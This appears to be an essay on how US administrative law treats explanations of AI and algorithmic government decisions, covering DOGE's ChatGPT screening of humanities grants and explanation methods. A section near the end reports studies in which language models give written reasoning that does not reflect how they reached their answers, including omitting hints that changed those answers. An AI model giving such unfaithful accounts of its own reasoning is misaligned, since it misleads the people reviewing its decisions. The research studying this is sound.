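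The paper argues that explanations generated for a machine's predictions do badly on the first three purposes. The prospect of a later explanation does not make a model more careful, and a model has no reputation to protect. The usual techniques produce clues for specialists that most people could not use in an appeal. Machine explanations do serve the fourth purpose, which alarms Wasserman Rozen and colleagues because a fluent explanation can win trust for a wrong decision. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

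This partly helps Coglianese and Lehr, who do not require an explanation of each prediction. But an error rate does not improve a model's predictions either. Their best reply is that the pressure to give reasons comes earlier, because FAA officials would have to defend the outcome variable, the threshold and the tests before refusing anybody. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that the effect on the people around a model is weak, but leave the question to further research.

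Coglianese and Lehr's doubts about usable explanations have held up less well. Caputo argues that current language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a claimant an individual explanation from the case file, the criteria and the findings. This would help her spot mistakes and focus an appeal on them. However, the explanation might not match the actual basis for the decision.

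In November 2025, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale objected to reasons without a reasoner, and even an accurate text would not meet that objection. An applicant can question an official who has considered her case, and the official can change his mind. The people who set the FAA's threshold could also answer questions, but they would have decided about applicants in general without considering her case.

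### The ozone limit

A success rate can be measured only over many similar cases, and some government decisions have none. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (early 2026), Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its national limit on ozone. ChatGPT confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. Coglianese compares such answers to the opinions of an overconfident taxi driver and says the EPA could not lawfully base a rule on ChatGPT's recommendation alone.

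The EPA essentially sets one national standard for each pollutant, so nobody can count how often the chatbot gets such questions right. How good a standard is also depends on its effects on people's health and the economy, whereas the chatbot was predicting likely words. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, compare several limits (including the existing one), and explain its choice.

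Coglianese still thinks, as he and Lehr did in 2019, that agencies may use AI even to help make policy if they can validate it. He goes further and says it would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious for an agency to deliberately refuse to use a tool proven better than people. That seems too strong as a general rule. A tool can be better on average and worse for one group, and an agency might reasonably reject it for that reason. Courts seldom review inaction, so the argument would mostly help someone challenging a decision an agency had made by the inferior method.

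Coglianese limited his conclusion about chatbots to the present, and AI agents can now do much of the analysis that he says the EPA must provide. An agent can collect the studies, estimate the effects of several limits and draft the report. The EPA could rely on such a report without knowing the agent's success rate, because its staff and critics could read the studies, rerun the calculations and dispute the assumptions, as they would with a consultant's work. The agency could also test the repeatable parts, for instance by having the agent forecast the costs of old regulations and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

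In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge a rule made with AI mostly on its face. If the rule shows that the agency weighed the evidence, answered serious comments and gave coherent reasons, judges will probably not ask how the agency used AI unless something makes them suspicious. An agency would be safer asking the AI for three possible standards, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, than adopting the only standard the AI proposed.

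When analysis takes little effort to produce, officials can more easily hide a decision they have already made. An official who wants a figure of 60 can ask an agent for the best case for it, and could have had an equally thorough case for 70 the same afternoon. A court could not tell this from the finished report, and would need to see the instructions and the discarded drafts.

### Chatbots in federal agencies

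Some officials have planned to use AI with far less analysis than this. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* cites press reports that senior staff at the Department of Transportation intended to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". Earlier, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut spending, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. The mass repeals it envisaged had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

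DOGE used a language model on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff asked it to find contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated the results as candidates for cancellation. Coglianese reports that the flagged contracts included some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

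Coglianese uses this as an example of trusting a confident answer, but it differs from the ozone question because the department had many contracts to sort. DOGE could have applied his and Lehr's test by asking hospital staff to label a few hundred of them and then counting the model's mistakes.

The use of ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel led to a lawsuit. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how two DOGE employees chose them. The endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short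 descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay within 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI. It gave the same label to a project to digitize books with movable flaps, on the ground that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI, but the DOGE employees overruled him. In the cancellation letters, which it sent under his name, DOGE cited the agency's "needs and priorities" but did not mention the screening.

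On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held that DOGE's grant cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, she rejected the government's description of ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed the answers. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported that she also blocked the government from carrying out the cancellations.

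None of these three grounds is the arbitrary and capricious test, so the ruling does not settle when an agency may rely on a chatbot. DOGE would have failed Coglianese and Lehr's version of that test, since it never defined what the tool was supposed to detect or checked how well it did so. But accuracy can justify a decision only if the government may lawfully pursue the aim, so better validation would not have made the cancellations lawful. Even a perfectly accurate detector of DEI projects would have selected grants by viewpoint.

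The case also shows that a court may need access to records to learn that the government used AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete basis for its decision, and none of them revealed the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Jones and Ünel expect courts usually to judge such decisions on their face, and a court that did so here would not have learned about ChatGPT.

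### Proposed standards

Ascher and Lewis think existing law requires agencies that write rules with AI to explain, at a minimum, how they chose, developed, and prompted the model, how they validated the output, and why they consider the results reliable. They derive this requirement from older cases on mathematical models, in which courts required agencies to explain their assumptions and methods.

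Ascher and Lewis also argue that officials have to think the problem through themselves. The APA lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration" of what the public has submitted, and they doubt that approving a machine's summary would count. Another risk is that a prompt may prevent an AI system from questioning the premise it was given at all, whereas an official who has made up his mind can still be persuaded. They call their analysis provisional, and it covers only the extreme case in which people rubber-stamp what the AI produces.

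Caputo proposes three changes to the law: a "Model and System Dossier", a rule about updates, and a new form of judicial deference. The dossier would become part of the record that courts review. It would list the system's data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, plans for monitoring it, and the official responsible. It would also show whether the people who review the system's output ever overrule it.

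The rule about updates would cover changes that significantly affect results, the factors behind them, or the people concerned. For example, if the FAA retrained its model and refusals doubled, it would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain the expected effects. If the new model effectively applied a different standard, the agency would have to follow the APA's procedure for amending a rule.

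Under "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, run the required tests and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo prefers this to making agencies translate a model's output into ordinary reasons, because a translation may show only that the agency can write a convincing explanation.

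His scheme would give agencies a motive to validate their models, something judges have rarely done. It depends on auditors skilled and independent enough to find problems, and he says the government bodies best placed to do the work would need more technical staff. It also suits some decisions better than others. Auditors could test the FAA's model on thousands of pilots. For the ozone limit, they could confirm that an agent copies figures correctly and does not invent studies, but a judge would still have to read the EPA's argument for choosing 60.

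## Whether the models themselves can be explained

Coglianese and Lehr also predict that technical advances will make machine learning "increasingly more explainable" and that agencies will probably be able to give individuals fairly detailed accounts of their own results. Their legal argument does not depend on this forecast, and they admit that statisticians had not yet rigorously tested much of the research behind it.

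The research concerns post hoc explanations, which analysts produce after training and without simplifying the model. Coglianese and Lehr sort them by whether they cover one person or a whole group, and by whether they show how much a variable matters or in which direction it pushes the forecast. For the age of applicants in the pilot example, this gives four possibilities:

| | How much age matters | Which way age pushes |
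|---|---|---|
| All applicants | How many more errors the model makes without age | A plot of the average forecast at each age |
| One applicant | How often her result changes when her age does | Not available, according to Coglianese and Lehr |

### Shuffling a pilot's age

To measure how much age matters across the group, an analyst can take the test data, leave every other record in place and deal the pilots' ages out among them at random. A pilot of 24 might now appear in the data as 58. The analyst reruns the model and counts the errors again:

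importance of age = (errors with ages shuffled − errors with true ages) ÷ errors with true ages

In Coglianese and Lehr's example, the model wrongly refuses 30 per cent more candidates when age is left out. In the invented figures used earlier, it wrongly refused 490 safe pilots out of 10,000. Without age, it would wrongly refuse 637.

Coglianese and Lehr treat removing a variable as an alternative to shuffling its values, but the two methods can give different estimates of the variable's importance. If the FAA removed age and retrained the model, the new model could partly compensate by using flight hours, which tend to rise with age. Age would then look less important than it did under shuffling.

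In the example, the analyst replaces one applicant's age with the ages of 1,000 other people, one at a time, and counts how often her result changes. It changes only 5 per cent of the time.

Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The 30 per cent increase amounts to 147 more mistakes among 10,000 pilots, so age may change the result only for people close to the threshold. An applicant whose flight recorder shows a series of dangerous landings could be so far over the threshold that her result would be the same at almost any other age.

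Coglianese and Lehr conclude that age probably had no bearing on her result, but the 5 per cent figure does not quite show that. Suppose her age and an old medical note were each enough for a refusal. Changing either one alone would not change the result, so both would look irrelevant. The analyst would have to change both at once to see that they mattered.

### Direction for a single applicant

Coglianese and Lehr say that explanations of the direction of a variable's effect "are available only on the group level". They warn that even if a group plot shows that the model generally favours older pilots, youth might have helped a particular applicant, given the rest of her record.

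The claim was wrong when Coglianese and Lehr made it. In 2015, the statistician Alex Goldstein and his co-authors had already published individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each person. To draw an applicant's line, the analyst runs the model with her age set to 20, 21, 22 and so on, keeps the rest of her record fixed, and plots the forecasts. If the line falls as age rises, being older would have helped her.

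LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in 2016, also shows whether each factor raises or lowers the forecast for one person. It creates many slightly altered copies of that person's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. A positive coefficient on age means a slightly higher age raises the forecast. Coglianese and Lehr cite another 2016 paper by the same researchers, but only in a footnote about group-level methods.

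The mistake makes their position look weaker than it is, since the FAA could tell the refused pilot more than they thought. But these methods only describe the model's behaviour, so more hours might lower her forecast without making her a safer pilot. Changing one value at a time can also create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old pilot with fifteen years' experience, whose forecasts mean little.

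### Simple models and good records

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, governments and companies should use models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denied that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized variables. Her main example was a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case.

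Coglianese and Lehr had declined this route in a footnote. They wrote that officials will rightly welcome complexity because it makes machine learning so powerful, and that the law puts no significant pressure on agencies to avoid it.

An agency can test, for each use, whether a more complex model is more accurate. The FAA could train a short points system on the same records and compare it with the complex model. If the complex model caught 160 of 200 dangerous pilots and the points system caught 158, with similar numbers of wrongful refusals, the FAA would have little reason to prefer the model it could not explain. If the points system caught only 110, the case for complexity would be strong. Rudin proposed requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. That requirement would fit Coglianese's own view that a sound justification shows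 why officials rejected the alternatives.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas pointed out in 2018 that a model people can read may still make no sense to them. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complicated to follow, and non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should predict anything. A rule that flagged taxpayers by the third letter of their surname would be non-intuitive. Post hoc explanations and simple models both deal with inscrutability, but to judge a non-intuitive rule, people need to know how the developers chose the data, the outcome variable and the tests. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document those choices.

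Selbst and Barocas's proposal for documentation is close to Coglianese and Lehr's demand that agencies justify a model's purpose and design, but Selbst and Barocas want the documents written during development, when they could still influence the design. Brauneis and Goodman add that contractors should have to tell the agency how they developed the algorithm, since an agency cannot document choices it never learned about.

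### When explanations disagree

Later research offers mixed support for the optimistic forecast. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly used post hoc explanation methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method but weighed against it according to another.

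The researchers then compared six methods on four sets of data, including COMPAS records on 4,937 defendants with only seven variables each. For a neural network trained on those records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about a simple regression. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

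Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. One may estimate the effect of a small change in a record, while another divides the gap between a person's forecast and the average. The danger is that an agency could run all six and send the applicant whichever explanation looked best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more often, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

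Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot reliably answer the question a refused pilot would ask. Their theorem covers methods that are "complete", meaning that the scores for all the variables add up to the gap between her forecast and a baseline such as the average:

sum of the scores = her forecast − average forecast

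The methods must also be "linear", meaning that if the variables do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, has both properties.

A model with a single variable shows the problem. Suppose the FAA predicted risk from flight hours alone, the average forecast was 2 per cent and the applicant's was 6 per cent. Her hours would have to get a score of +4 points, because there is nothing else to account for the gap. They would get that score whether ten more hours would raise her forecast or lower it. The theorem extends this to models with many variables. If the model can take sufficiently varied forms, as neural networks can, then for any such method:

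chance of correctly confirming a pattern + chance of correctly rejecting it ≤ 1

Each chance here is the worst case across all the models. Someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would score exactly 1.

The theorem does not rule out better results on the models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each explanation method to judge, for example, whether raising a variable would raise the prediction. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, the form most agency records take, but no better than guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions whose variables are correlated. It also shows that scoring such variables as a group can work, so the FAA might do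 better to score age and flight hours together as "experience".

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with different inputs and observing the results. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect, more than 90 per cent of the time, whether a model was sensitive to any of ten variables, with no false alarms. An agency that has its own model can easily do this many runs. The forecast that models will become more explainable therefore looks right for specific questions, such as whether forty more hours would have changed the result, but much weaker for a general score of how much each variable "contributed".

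### Written reasoning

Caputo's warning that a language model's explanation may not match the real basis for its decision has experimental support. In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing the internal features of a model that lead to its output, and used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an agency could not have used it to check every decision.

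A test that takes less work is to add a hint towards one answer to a multiple-choice question and see whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the hint in its written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. An earlier study found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain, since different ways of classifying the same responses gave results almost 13 percentage points apart.

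When the hint was another person's opinion, the average rate was 53.9 per cent. A caseworker's note in a disability file saying "I doubt this claim" could have a similar effect, and the claimant might never learn of it. Young also found that words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so an agency that kept only the final answers would lose much of the evidence.

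Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. They stopped the reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

Steps that looked similar could have very different effects. In one geometry problem, a general remark about checking for errors changed nothing, whereas a remark about one point's coordinates raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models that read the reasoning were only partly able to identify the important steps. Even a model trained for the task did poorly when the original answer was correct.

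These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, but one result is relevant to government work. On easier problems, fewer responses contained any reasoning step that affected the answer, because the answer was often settled before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues cite other research suggesting that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. If the same holds for benefit claims, the explanations will be least informative in routine cases, which agencies most want to automate.

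Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* considers whether step-by-step reasoning could help agencies satisfy the APA. Ping argues that an agency's model should use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and describe the process it actually followed. The last requirement draws on the Supreme Court's 1943 *Chenery* decision, under which agencies generally cannot defend a decision with reasons they supply later. Ping is hopeful about step-by-step reasoning in the long run but doubts that it is good enough yet.

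The research supports Ping's doubts about whether a model's stated reasons reflect its calculations, but *Chenery* probably requires less than Ping suggests. *Chenery* concerns the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and courts do not usually ask whether those reasons match an official's actual thinking. If an official checks a model's reasons against the file and adopts them before the decision, they are not after-the-fact reasons, even if they do not match the model's calculations.

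An agency would still have a problem if the stated reason made no difference to the result, but it can test for that. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. If a refusal letter cites a claimant's March income as the reason, the agency can lower that figure and run the case again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter may have given the wrong reason, or she may have failed on a second ground that it left out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes altering the written reasoning instead. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the reasoning. Developers can also train models to do better on such tests, so the rates of 2025 and 2026 are not a permanent limit.

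### How people respond to explanations

Coglianese and Lehr hope that well-designed algorithms might even increase public trust. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested whether trust depends more on access to an algorithm or on an explanation of its decision. Participants read about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation had the larger effect, and it partly increased trust in the human decision-maker too. But the effects differed between the two scenarios, so they may not carry over to other decisions.

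Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the study in China. Explanation again increased trust, but so did access, and the effects were greater where officials had more discretion. These results fit Coglianese and Lehr's view that reasons matter more than code. But the explanations concerned individual decisions, and Coglianese and Lehr think US law does not require explanations of that kind.

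Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared different kinds of reasons more directly. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about matters such as a nursery place, and asked them to rate the fairness of each on a seven-point scale. For automated decisions, the average rating rose by the following amounts compared with a letter that gave no reasons:

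| Reason in the letter | Increase in fairness rating |
|---|---|
| "The applicable regulations" | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 1.10 |
| Why this application failed | 1.22 |

When given no reasons or only general ones, people rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones. Individual reasons cut the gap to about 0.2 points. None of the letters included error rates, so the experiment did not test the justification that Coglianese and Lehr propose. Still, general criteria raised ratings less than half as much as individual reasons did.

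A higher rating does not mean that the explanation was good, since even the empty reference to regulations raised ratings a little. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version of a Dutch police tool on samples of 717 and 1,005 people and found that any kind of explanation increased trust, perhaps because it showed that the government had made an effort. A better experiment would put mistakes in some of the decisions and measure which explanations helped people find them.

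In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that explanations did not affect police officers' trust in AI recommendations. The officers followed the advice when it matched their own judgement, so an explanation may do little to help an official whose initial judgement is wrong.

Surveys of the general public may also be a poor guide to the views of the people these systems affect most. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers reward them for guessing accurately. Offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome the recipients' basic opposition.
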